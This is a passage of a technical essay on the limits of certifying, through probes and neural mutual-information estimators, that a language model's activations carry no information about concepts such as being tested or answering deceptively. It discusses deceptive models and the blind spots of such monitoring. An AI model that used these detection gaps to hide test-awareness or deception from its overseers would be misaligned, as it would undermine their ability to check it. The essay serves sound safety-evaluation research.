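Suppose the model answers deceptively 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% of the time on the other half. Overall, 20% of answers are deceptive, so the entropy of the honest-or-deceptive label is 0.722 bits. Knowing the prompt reduces the average uncertainty to 0.675 bits, so the mutual information between prompt and label is only 0.047 bits. The remaining 0.675 bits come from random sampling, which no probe at the end of the prompt could predict.

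The mutual information between an activation and such a label can be zero, but only if every prompt has the same chance of a deceptive answer. That would hardly be reassuring, because the mutual information is zero for a model that always deceives and for one that deceives 20% of the time whatever the prompt.

Information is lost when the model samples a word. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to the model's next-token probabilities, so these probabilities also contain the full bit about the test label, although a single sampled word may not. The model's later activations also depend on the words it has already sampled. If the prompt and the finished answer together determine whether the answer is deceptive, the activation at the answer's last token contains all of $H(Y)$. Some labels depend on facts outside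 the text, such as whether the user really works for the developer. For these, the activation contains only as much information about the label as the text does, which may be very little.

### Rounding

The theorem concerns real numbers, but computers round. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying an arbitrary token takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations. Some long prompts must therefore produce the same last-token activation, so the mapping from prompts to activations cannot be strictly injective on real hardware.

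But most of those possible prompts are gibberish. Von Strauss looked for pairs of prompts with identical last-token activations in Llama 3 and Qwen models, drawing the prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. There were none at 16 bits or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

He also derives how much rounding is safe. If the spacing between permitted values is $\delta$, each of the $d$ numbers moves by at most $\delta/2$, and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two activations at distance $m$ cannot meet if each moves by less than $m/2$, so there are no collisions as long as

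$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two prompts in the set.

Precision can also run out on short prompts. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) gave the model Gemma 7B pairs of prompts containing long runs of the digit 1, with one extra 1 in the second prompt. At about 50 digits, the difference between the two final activations was close to the smallest the machine could represent. They prove that, if information about position fades with distance, this difference shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Once the two final activations are identical, the model must respond to both prompts in the same way. A label such as "the number of ones is even" can therefore vanish from the last token's activation. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart.

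But a few collisions don't reduce the mutual information to zero, which would require that no activation change the probability of either label. If a share $c$ of prompts have an activation that some other prompt shares, the collisions remove at most $c$ bits of information about a yes-or-no label that the prompt determines. Tests and ordinary prompts usually differ in many words, and these experiments give no evidence that they collide on a large scale. Rounding therefore doesn't establish that the information is absent, though it does show that some differences between activations are tiny. Adding enough noise to the activations would hide those differences, which is one way to make absence provable.

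### One position, or an average

A developer may read only some of the activations. Only activations at the last position can depend on the entire prompt. If a user writes 200 ordinary words and then mentions that this is a test, the activation at the hundredth word can contain information about the test only if the words up to that point hint at it. Likewise, before the first attention layer, each activation depends only on its own token and position, as in the example of the code word and the report. In both cases, the activation may contain no information about the label, but activations a few tokens or layers later still can.

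Averaging over positions can also destroy information. In a model that adds a vector $P_i$ for position $i$ to the vector $E_{s_i}$ for the token there, the average over $T$ tokens before the first layer is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(E_{s_i} + P_i\right).$$

Before the first attention layer, the average of the word vectors is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so no probe on the average could determine who bit whom. After that layer, the vectors depend on word order and their averages will usually differ, although the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover averages. In any case, the researcher takes the average, while the model keeps using the separate vectors.

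### What a component could extract

The better reply is to accept that the information is there and ask whether the model can extract it. With many public-key ciphers, an encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, but nobody can read it in practice without the private key. If someone encrypts "this is a test" and gives a model the encrypted message and the public key, the activations determine the original message, but we would not say that the model knows it is being tested.

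In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose making "can get at it" precise by estimating how much information a component of a network could extract, using a probe with the same architecture as that component. This estimates V-information, where the family V contains every function the component could compute. They applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Their probe had the form of an attention head, but they trained its weights from scratch to predict a sentence's syntax tree.

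They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models. A more restricted probe, which used one matrix where an attention head has two, extracted at most 23 bits. A probe even slightly simpler than the model component it imitates can therefore understate what that component could extract. The attention probe extracted far less from an untrained network, a difference that mutual information misses.

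A component may not use information that it could extract. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled syntax trees. But a component cannot use what it cannot extract, so a failure to extract can support a claim of absence. A result about one attention head covers only that head, though, and several layers together may be able to compute a label that no single head could. To show that the model cannot use the label from a middle layer onwards, a probe must mirror all the layers above it, which may be half the model. A linear probe is the right match only at the final layer, where all that remains is a linear map that produces the next-token probabilities.

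A trained probe gives only a lower bound here too, so a real attention head could perhaps extract more than 28.0 bits from BERT.

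## Running a neural mutual information estimator near zero

A neural mutual information estimator trains a network, called the critic, to score whether an activation and a label belong together. It then converts the scores into an estimate of mutual information. Researchers designed these estimators for high-dimensional data and have tested them mostly on large values. With a balanced yes-or-no label, mutual information cannot exceed 0.693 nats, and a developer who wants to claim that a concept is absent cares about values below about 0.007 nats, or 0.01 bits.

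### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, half of them tests, with one activation $x$ and one label $y$ for each. The developer sets aside 2,000 prompts and trains the estimator on the other 8,000. A real pair is an activation with its own label, and a shuffled pair is an activation with the label of a randomly chosen prompt. Shuffled pairs have the same activations and the same mix of labels as real pairs, but their labels are independent of their activations. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of real pairs, $p(x,y)$, and that of shuffled pairs, $p(x)p(y)$.

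The critic takes an activation and a label and returns a score $T(x,y)$. Training adjusts the critic's weights to maximize an objective, which requires high scores for real pairs and low scores for shuffled ones. The developer then computes the same objective on the 2,000 held-out prompts and reports the result.

MINE (mutual information neural estimation) uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right].$$

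The first average is over real pairs and the second over shuffled pairs. The two sides are equal when $T$ is the logarithm of the density ratio

$$r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)p(y)},$$

plus any constant. For every other critic, the right side is too low by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, just as a classifier probe's bound is.

The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids taking the logarithm of an average:

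$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T-1}\right].$$

InfoNCE works on batches of $K$ real pairs. For each activation, it compares the score of the activation's own label with an average over all the labels in the batch. If $s_{ij}$ is the critic's score for activation $i$ with label $j$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\left(s_{ii} - \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}\Big)\right).$$

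The expected value of this quantity is also a lower bound on mutual information.

For a yes-or-no label, these estimators offer nothing that a classifier probe does not. Any critic defines a classifier with probabilities

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{T(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{T(x,y)}.$$

If we put these probabilities into the probe's bound, $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X)$, we get

$$\mathbb{E}[T(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[T(x,y)] - \log \mathbb{E}[Z(x)].$$

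The right side is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, so the classifier built from MINE's critic always gives a bound at least as high as MINE's own. InfoNCE approximates $Z(x)$ from the labels in the batch, but when there are only two labels and their frequencies are known, the developer can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly. Neural estimators are more useful when both variables are high-dimensional, as with pairs of images.

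### SMILE, difference-of-entropies and CLUB

SMILE clips the critic's scores to a fixed range, such as −5 to 5, before taking exponentials in the Donsker–Varadhan bound. This reduces variance, but it can make the subtracted term too small and the estimate too high. With a balanced yes-or-no label, $\log r$ never exceeds 0.693, so clipping at 5 has almost no effect.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, estimate mutual information without a critic. Their difference-of-entropies estimator fits one model to the distribution of $X$ and another to the distribution of $X$ given $Y$, estimates an entropy from each, and subtracts the second from the first. A poor fit makes either entropy estimate too high, and since the two errors need not cancel, the difference can be too high or too low. For pairs of related news articles, the estimator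 gave 120 bits. For shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.38 bits with articles and −2.64 bits with translated sentences. McAllester and Stratos describe these results as close to zero, which is fair compared with 120 bits. But a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and both errors are more than twice that.

CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, sounds like what a claim of absence needs. It rests on the inequality

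$$I(X;Y) \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[\log p(y \mid x)].$$

This holds because the right side minus the mutual information is the average over labels of $\log p(y) - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}[\log p(y \mid x)]$, which is never negative, since $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y \mid x)$ and the logarithm is concave. For the faint hint that is right 55% of the time, the formula gives 0.0145 bits, about twice the true value of 0.0072.

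The guarantee needs the true $p(y \mid x)$, which nobody has, and anyone who knew it could calculate the mutual information directly. In practice, users replace it with a learned $q(y \mid x)$, so the result may not be an upper bound. If the learned model outputs 50% for every activation, the two terms are equal and the "upper bound" is zero, even if the activations completely determine the label. With the true probabilities, the result in that case would be infinite, because half of the shuffled pairs would have a label with probability zero.

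### The cap and the variance

InfoNCE cannot return more than the logarithm of the batch size $K$. The average inside its logarithm includes the activation's own label, so it is at least $e^{s_{ii}}/K$ and no term can exceed $\log K$. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested estimators on variables with up to 128 nats of mutual information. InfoNCE levelled off at 6.24 nats, the logarithm of 512. At 128 nats, its standard deviation over ten runs was about a ten-millionth of a nat, so close agreement between runs is little evidence of accuracy.

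InfoNCE's estimate is capped at the log of the batch size, but the cap hardly matters for a yes-or-no label. With a batch of 64, the cap is 4.16 nats, six times the label's maximum of 0.693. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that with a finite batch, InfoNCE falls short of the mutual information even if its critic is perfect. But if the activations fully reveal a balanced label, InfoNCE with a perfect critic and a batch of 64 would return about 0.685 of the 0.693 nats.

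MINE and NWJ have no such cap, but their variance can grow exponentially with the true value. With the best critic, each shuffled pair contributes $r(x,y)$ to the exponential term, up to a constant factor. Over shuffled pairs, this ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[r^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[r] - 1 \ge e^{I(X;Y)} - 1.$$

The last step holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. If the true value is 10 nats, the average over 10,000 shuffled pairs has a standard error of at least 1.48 around a mean of 1. McAllester and Stratos explain that extremely rare events can dominate such an average, and most samples contain none of them. (They also prove that no distribution-free lower bound can grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size, which again matters only for large values.)

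With a balanced yes-or-no label, $r(x,y) = 2p(y \mid x)$, which is never more than 2. The variance of $r$ over shuffled pairs is then at most 1, so its mean over 10,000 shuffled pairs has a standard error of at most 0.01.

Ordinary sampling noise still limits precision near zero. For a faint hint, the logarithm of the ratio has a variance of about $2I$, so with a perfect critic and $n$ held-out prompts, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2I/n}$. The estimate is typically two standard errors above zero when

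$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}} = \frac{I}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{8}{I}.$$

Detecting the hint that is right 55% of the time, which carries 0.005 nats, takes about 1,600 held-out prompts. Detecting a hint of 0.0001 bits (about 0.00007 nats) takes about 115,000. Both figures assume that the perfect critic is already known.

### A critic that has learned nothing

Suppose training fails and the critic gives every pair the same score $c$. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is then $c - \log e^c = 0$, and every term of InfoNCE is also zero. NWJ gives $c - e^{c-1}$, which is zero if training has moved $c$ to its best value of 1 and negative otherwise. A different random seed or another thousand prompts would not change these values. The developer would report 0.000 ± 0.000, which looks like strong evidence that the model lacks the concept.

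The estimate can be zero even when training succeeds. In the example of the code word and the report, the two activations together carry the full bit, but a linear critic that reads both does best by giving every pair the same score. Its objective settles at zero, the held-out value is also zero, and more data would not help.

If the prompt determines a balanced binary label and different prompts always produce different activations, the activations contain the full 0.693 nats of information about the label. An estimate near zero therefore shows only that this critic, with this training, could not recover the label from them.

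Too little data can have the same effect. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tested estimators on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared exactly 4 bits, varying how many hidden dimensions carried the shared information. With 10 hidden dimensions, a few hundred pairs were enough for a good estimate. With 500, each dimension carried only 0.008 bits, and the InfoNCE estimate stayed far below 4 bits even with about 100,000 pairs and an oversized critic.

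The estimator went from failing to succeeding fairly abruptly as the number of pairs increased. Below a threshold, its estimate was near zero whatever the size of the critic's internal representation. In a simplified Gaussian model, Abdelaleem and colleagues derive that this threshold grows with the square of the number of hidden dimensions and is inversely proportional to the mutual information. With the same number of dimensions, the estimator therefore needs about a hundred times as many pairs at 0.04 bits as at 4 bits, so a sample large enough for a good estimate at 4 bits can give an estimate near zero at 0.04 bits.

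Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026), in *ML-PWS*, report a clear case in which three estimators missed information that was present. They simulated a signal that changed the size of the fluctuations in a two-part output but left its average at zero. MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE all returned values near zero. The paper's own method, ML-PWS, learns a model of the output given the signal and uses it to calculate a lower bound on the mutual information. It reached the correct value with about 1,000 training examples. ML-PWS had an advantage because it assumed Gaussian fluctuations at each step and the simulated fluctuations were exactly Gaussian, but its result still shows that the information could be extracted.

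### Scoring the critic on its training data

A critic can memorise its training labels just as a probe can, which makes the estimate on the training data too high. With 4,000 prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers, even a linear critic can usually fit random labels.

Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked such overfitting during training, with 256 pairs and with 16,384. The estimate on the training data started too low, passed the true 4 bits and kept rising, although with InfoNCE it stopped near the cap. The curve did not show where the estimate became too high. The estimate on held-out data rose for a while and then collapsed. Such a collapse can take the held-out estimate below zero. A strongly negative value is a sign of overfitting, and a developer who rounds it up to zero hides that sign.

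Their protocol stops training when the held-out value peaks but reports the training value at that point. They argue that the held-out value is usually too low, and on their synthetic data the training value was closer to the truth. This is sensible for someone who wants an accurate number, but the result is no longer a lower bound. It is not an upper bound either, because the argument assumes that the critic is already close to the best possible one, which a developer who claims the concept is absent would have to prove.

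Abdelaleem and colleagues stress that their procedure never significantly overestimated mutual information, which protects scientists from false discoveries. They call modest underestimation "not a major concern" because it shrinks as the sample grows. But underestimation is the more dangerous error when the goal is to show that a model lacks a concept.

### What recent tests measured

Abdelaleem and colleagues ran their protocol on a standard suite of 40 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, using 10,000 samples of each. The protocol repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, extrapolates to an infinite sample, and marks the result as unreliable if the trend is too curved. One of the hardest datasets twists two three-dimensional variables into spirals and has a true mutual information of 1.02 nats. A critic with 16 units in each hidden layer gave 0.69 ±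 0.04, and one with 256 units gave 0.99 ± 0.05.

The smaller critic's error was about eight times its stated uncertainty. Abdelaleem and colleagues write that the protocol identifies critics that are too small, but the estimate of 0.69 passed their own numerical criteria. In the five-dimensional version, the small critic's estimate of 0.64 ± 0.04 also passed, while the larger critic's nearly correct estimate of 1.04 ± 0.08 failed. The criteria test how an estimate changes with sample size, and an estimate can be stable because the critic keeps missing the same part of the dependence. In the extreme case, a constant critic would give an estimate of zero on every subset.

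Ryu and colleagues introduced InfoNCE-anchor, a variant of InfoNCE, in October 2025. InfoNCE trains the critic to pick the real match from a set of candidates, which leaves the overall scale of its scores undetermined. The anchor adds sets in which no candidate is a real match, which fixes the scale. The critic then estimates the density ratio itself, and the average of the ratio's logarithm over real pairs is the mutual information estimate.

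Tests of InfoNCE-anchor used Gaussian variables, images of handwritten digits and BERT's representations of film reviews, with a batch size of 64 and 20 runs per setting. InfoNCE-anchor followed the true mutual information more closely than the other estimators on all three. The true values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, whereas the maximum for a yes-or-no label is 1 bit. A critic that does not distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones would learn a ratio of 1 everywhere, and InfoNCE-anchor would also return zero.

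The July 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues includes cases where the true mutual information is zero. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE had an error of 0.00 for these in every setting they completed, but a program that always outputs zero would have the same error. WKL, which estimates densities from the distances between neighbouring points, seems to have behaved like such a program. On 16-dimensional representations of photographs, it was tested at true values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.3 nats, and its error equalled the true value each time, to two decimal places. KSG, a similar method, was within 0.01 nats at every level, so only the tests at nonzero values distinguish it from WKL.

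The critics also did worse when the dependence was harder to find. With 10,000 samples of Gaussian variables and a true value of 1 nat, the error was 0.02 for InfoNCE and MINE and 0.03 for NWJ. Foresti and colleagues then bent the variables into S-shaped surfaces with an invertible transformation, which preserves mutual information. The true value was still 1 nat, but the error rose to 0.56 for InfoNCE, 0.27 for MINE and 0.28 for NWJ. On unprocessed images of handwritten digits with a true value of 0.5 nats, the error was 0.24 for MINE and 0.41 for NWJ. They report the size of these errors but not their direction. If NWJ's estimate for the digits was too low, as lower bounds usually are, it was about 0.09 nats.

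They report bias and variance by sample size only for a true value of 8 nats. These are the means and standard deviations over ten runs for one of their distributions, a pair of four-dimensional variables with uniform components:

| Training samples | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.16 ± 0.89 | 4.57 ± 0.14 | 4.13 ± 0.24 |
| 316 | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 5.11 ± 0.06 | 4.67 ± 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.91 ± 0.12 | 5.39 ± 0.07 | 4.97 ± 0.08 |
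| 10,000 | 5.78 ± 0.01 | 5.48 ± 0.13 | 5.05 ± 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 5.86 ± 0.01 | 5.50 ± 0.08 | 5.14 ± 0.07 |

With 100,000 samples, InfoNCE's estimate is more than 2 nats too low, an error about 200 times the estimate's standard deviation. Part of the error comes from the upper limit on InfoNCE's estimates, which doesn't matter for a yes-or-no label. But MINE and NWJ have no such limit, and their estimates are also more than 2 nats too low. With 316 samples, InfoNCE's estimate is less than a tenth of the true mutual information.

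None of these three sets of tests covers the small nonzero values that matter for a claim of absence. The smallest true value in the suite of 40 datasets is 0.18 nats. The tests by Ryu and colleagues start at 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. Those by Foresti and colleagues include zero, but the next value is 0.5 nats for images and 1 nat for most synthetic data. A ceiling of 0.01 bits is 0.007 nats, so even 0.18 nats is about 26 times too large to test an estimator at that level.

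### Larger critics, shuffled labels and planted signals

A user can train larger critics and check whether the held-out estimate rises. If it does, the smaller critic was missing information, as with the spirals. If it doesn't, the critics may have found everything, or they may all be missing the same thing. Foresti and colleagues varied hidden-layer width from 16 to 128 units on one-dimensional variables. With 1,000 samples or more, width made little difference to the average error, which stayed above 1 nat. Agreement between different objectives is also weak evidence that an estimate is right, since MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE agreed on a wrong answer in the simulation by Reinhardt and colleagues. Changing the input may help more than enlarging the critic. Foresti and colleagues found that estimators that failed on unprocessed photographs were nearly perfect once a separate network had compressed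 the images.

Shuffling the labels before the whole procedure, including training, makes the true mutual information zero. An estimate clearly above zero then points to a fault, such as scoring the critic on its training data. Repeating the shuffle also shows how much the estimate varies by chance. If the estimate with the real labels is higher than all 99 estimates with shuffled labels, the developer has evidence at the 1% level that the activations contain information about the labels. If it falls among them, the activations may contain no such information, or they may contain information that the estimator can't detect. WKL would pass this check on the photographs.

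The developer has to plant a signal of known size to find out how small a signal the procedure can detect. One way is to toss a fair coin for each prompt, use the result as the label, and add one number to the activation that matches the label 55% of the time. The coin is independent of the prompt, so the mutual information between the activation and the label is 0.0072 bits. Repeating this with different coins and match rates shows which signals the estimator finds reliably. The developer should also plant a number that reveals the label on 1% of prompts and is blank on the rest, which gives 0.01 bits.

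An estimator may be much better at finding one of these signals than the other. Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on a distribution that alternates between an uninformative state and a highly informative one. When the true mutual information was 3 nats, InfoNCE's error was 1.02 on this distribution and 0.06 on Gaussian variables. They suggest that estimators often fail to learn the parts of a distribution where the density ratio varies most.

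A signal planted as a single extra number is also far easier to find than most things a network encodes. A harder version of the test applies an invertible transformation to the whole activation after planting the signal, which scrambles the activation but keeps the mutual information the same. If the estimator can detect 0.0072 bits in the plain version but needs 0.1 bits in the scrambled one, the developer should report both limits. Neither limit carries over to the dangerous concept, because nobody knows how the model would encode it. Testing the procedure on real concepts that the model is known to represent only partly addresses this problem.

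## Why samples alone give no upper bound

Planting a signal shows how well an estimator finds that one signal. Claiming that a concept is absent requires an upper confidence bound on the mutual information that holds however the model encodes it. Neither a better estimator nor a larger sample can supply a useful one. If activations vary continuously, an upper bound valid for every distribution must be nearly 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label about 95% of the time, even when the activations contain no information about the label.

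The better-known theorem by McAllester and Stratos limits lower bounds, so it has little bearing on absence.

### The limit on lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos consider any rule that turns $N$ samples into a number and guarantees, for every distribution, that the number is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. They prove that with 50 samples or more, such a rule returns at most

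$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with probability at least 96%, whatever distribution the data come from.

The proof works with entropy, because the mutual information of two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either. Take a variable with an enormous number of possible values. Keep the $kN^2$ most probable values unchanged, where $k$ is a constant, and spread the remaining probability evenly over another $kN^2$ values. Each of these new values has a probability of at most $1/(kN^2)$, so a sample of size $N$ will rarely contain any of them twice. The same is true of the rare values of the original variable. When none of these rare values repeat, the two variables produce the same pattern of counts (how many values appear once, how many appear twice, and so on), which is the only information about entropy in a sample. But the altered variable has only $2kN^2$ possible values, so its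 entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2) = 2\ln N + \ln 2k$. A rule that is valid for the altered variable must stay below this number, so it will usually stay below the same number on the original variable. With $k = 34$, for example, $\ln 2k$ is 4.2, which the 5 in the theorem covers. For continuous variables, McAllester and Stratos first sort the values into bins.

This contradicts a theorem in the 2018 paper that introduced MINE, which said that accurate estimates need a number of samples that grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the quantity being averaged. MINE averages $e^T$ over shuffled pairs, where $T$ is the critic's score, but the proof uses the range of $T$. If scores run from 0 to 10, $e^T$ runs from 1 to about 22,000. The corrected argument therefore requires a number of samples that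 grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

With 10,000 samples, the theorem limits guaranteed lower bounds to 23.4 nats. This doesn't matter for a balanced yes-or-no label, which can carry at most 0.693 nats, but it does for someone who wants to certify that two images share 100 nats. The theorem doesn't limit estimates that come without guarantees. Foresti and colleagues found that estimators built on generative models, which give no guarantee in either direction, can track large values that MINE and InfoNCE miss, although these estimators tend to overestimate when there are few samples.

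### Noise and a lookup table

The result that settles whether samples alone can certify absence takes only a few lines to derive. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) and *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) use the construction behind it to study confidence intervals for the probability of a label. This section applies it to mutual information.

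Suppose the activations have a continuous distribution, so the same activation never occurs twice, and the label is a fair coin toss independent of them. The mutual information between the activations and the label is then zero. We call this data source "noise".

Now build a second source. Draw $M$ activations from the same distribution, toss a coin once for each, and write the activations and their labels in a table. The table stays fixed from then on, and each sample is a row picked at random. Anyone who has the table can look up the label for any activation, so the activation determines the label and the mutual information is $H(Y)$. (This is 1 bit apart from a tiny shortfall, since the table may not contain exactly as many yeses as noes.)

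A developer with $n$ samples can tell the two sources apart only if some row appears more than once. If no row repeats, the developer has $n$ fresh activations with $n$ fresh coin tosses, exactly as noise would have produced. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of samples, and the two samples in each pair come from the same row with probability $1/M$, so the probability of any repeat is at most $n^2/2M$.

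Let $U$ be an upper bound that is valid with 95% confidence for every distribution. It must be valid for the table, where the true value is $H(Y)$, so there $U$ is at least $H(Y)$ with probability 0.95. Since the samples look the same apart from repeats,

$$P_{\text{noise}}\big(U \ge H(Y)\big) \;\ge\; 0.95 - \frac{n^2}{2M}.$$

With $n$ = 100,000 and $M = 10^{13}$, the last term is 0.0005, so on pure noise the upper bound must be practically 1 bit at least 94.95% of the time. Increasing $M$ brings this figure as close to 95% as we like, and a larger sample only requires a larger table. A developer could match this performance without looking at any data, by reporting 1 bit with probability 95% and zero otherwise.

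The argument holds for any method of computing $U$, including a neural estimator, the best of a thousand probes, or an expert's reading of the samples. It also holds when the true value is not zero. If the activations contain 0.3 bits about the label, the table can hold real pairs of activations and labels, and a valid upper bound must again be close to $H(Y)$.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) set a closely related result as an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The reader has to prove that no test can confidently conclude that two variables are independent, even if the only possibility it has to rule out is that one variable completely determines the other.

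A probe's lower bound still holds under the same trick, because it depends only on that probe's average penalty. An upper bound must hold for every possible predictor, including one that has memorised the table.

### Is a lookup table too far-fetched?

The argument also works without the unrealistic assumption that a language model draws its activations from a list of $10^{13}$ random points. The activations can keep their original distribution. We can divide the space of activations into $M$ cells of equal probability, toss a coin once for each cell to choose its label, and give every activation the label of its cell. The label is again a function of the activation, and the samples look like noise unless two of them fall in the same cell, which has the same small probability as before. It will therefore not help a developer to run the model on more unlabelled prompts, even if they learn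 exactly how its activations are distributed. Lee and Barber note the same about their own result, which relies only on uncertainty about how the label depends on the activation.

The labelling rule can be simple enough to compute in a few lines of code. Suppose the label is yes when an even number of the first 44 numbers in the activation are positive. The signs of these numbers divide the space into $2^{44}$ cells, or about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, someone who knows 43 of them can do no better than guess the label. A developer who suspects this rule can confirm it with a few dozen samples, but there are far more such rules than anyone could check.

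When the prompt determines the label, an upper bound of 1 bit is correct. The impossibility result matters more for labels such as whether the user really works for the developer, where the true value may be close to zero but samples alone cannot prove it.

### Waiting for the same activation twice

Mutual information is low when $\pi(x)$, the probability that the label is yes given activation $x$, stays close to the overall share of yes labels. Good confidence intervals for $\pi(x)$ would therefore give an upper bound on mutual information. Barber asks how short such intervals can be if they must be valid for every distribution. She requires only that they contain $\pi(x)$ for 95% of new activations on average, not for each activation separately.

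She proves that if each individual activation has probability zero, the intervals must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, 95% of the time. Even when $\pi(x)$ is 0.5 everywhere, her formula gives an average interval length of at least 0.95, however large the sample. Reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 95%, and an empty interval otherwise, meets the same 95% requirement with an average length of 0.95.

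Repeated activations are what could change this, and Lee and Barber work out how many are needed. They define the effective support size as the smallest number of distinct values that together cover most of the probability, such as 90%. If this number is much larger than $n^2$, valid intervals cannot become short. If it is some smaller number $M$, the best possible length shrinks in proportion to

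$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}.$$

With 100,000 samples, $n^2$ is $10^{10}$. For a million distinct values, the formula gives 0.1, ignoring constants.

Their method shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose one activation has occurred twice, and the developer's guess for $\pi(x)$ is 0.5. Score the pair +1/4 if its two labels agree and −1/4 if they differ. The expected score is the squared distance between the true $\pi(x)$ and the guess. If the labels are noise, about half of the pairs agree and the scores average out to zero, whereas with a lookup table every pair agrees. If the $M$ values are equally likely, the developer can expect about $n^2/2M$ pairs:

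| Distinct values $M$ | Expected pairs among 100,000 samples |
|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 5,000 |
| $10^8$ | 50 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.5 |
| $10^{13}$ | 0.0005 |

With a million possible values, more than 90% never occur in the sample of 5,000 pairs, but the sample still gives a good idea of whether labels are predictable on average.

Computers store activations with finite precision, so the number of possible values is finite, but it is too large for this to help. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has about $10^{19{,}728}$ possible values. If they were all equally likely, the developer would need around $10^{9{,}864}$ samples before repeats became common. The effective support size is much smaller because it counts only activations that are likely to occur. But different prompts almost always have different activations, so it is roughly the number of different prompts that people write.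 If every prompt had only 20 words, with ten equally likely choices for each, there would be $10^{20}$ prompts, and the developer would need around ten billion labelled samples to reach the same threshold.

Coarser representations, with few enough values that repeats are common, do make upper bounds possible. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, work out how many samples it takes to distinguish zero mutual information from at least $\varepsilon$, whatever the probabilities of the values. For a yes-or-no label and an activation with $M$ possible values, the answer is the smaller of

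$$\frac{2^{1/4}M^{3/4}}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2^{1/3}M^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For a million values and $\varepsilon$ = 0.007 nats, this is about five million samples. That is far more than the thousand or so at which repeats begin, because the dependence to be detected is so weak and the values may have very unequal probabilities.

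In one case a developer can produce repeats on purpose. If the label is whether the model's answer will be deceptive, the developer can sample two answers to the same prompt, which gives two independent labels for exactly the same activation at the end of the prompt. Let $p$ be the overall share of deceptive answers. Both answers to a prompt are deceptive with probability $\mathbb{E}[\pi(X)^2]$, and a standard inequality between the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences gives

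$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi(X)^2] - p^2}{p(1-p)} \text{ nats}.$$

Both $p$ and $\mathbb{E}[\pi(X)^2]$ are averages, so the developer can put confidence bounds on them without assuming anything about the activations. If the model deceives on 10% of answers to half of the prompts and 30% of answers to the other half, the right side is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.0625 nats, or 0.09 bits, while the true value is 0.047 bits. The impossibility result does not apply here because the developer is no longer limited to independent samples. This method does not help with a label like "this prompt is a test", because a second draw would always give the same label.

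### Assuming that the label probability is smooth

In the lookup table, $\pi(x)$ jumps between 0 and 1 from one activation to the next. Statisticians usually exclude such functions by assuming smoothness. They measure it by an exponent $b$, where $b = 1$ means that $\pi(x)$ changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, and larger values place similar limits on its derivatives. If the activation has $d$ dimensions, the best achievable error in estimating $\pi(x)$ from $n$ samples is about

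$$n^{-b/(2b+d)}.$$

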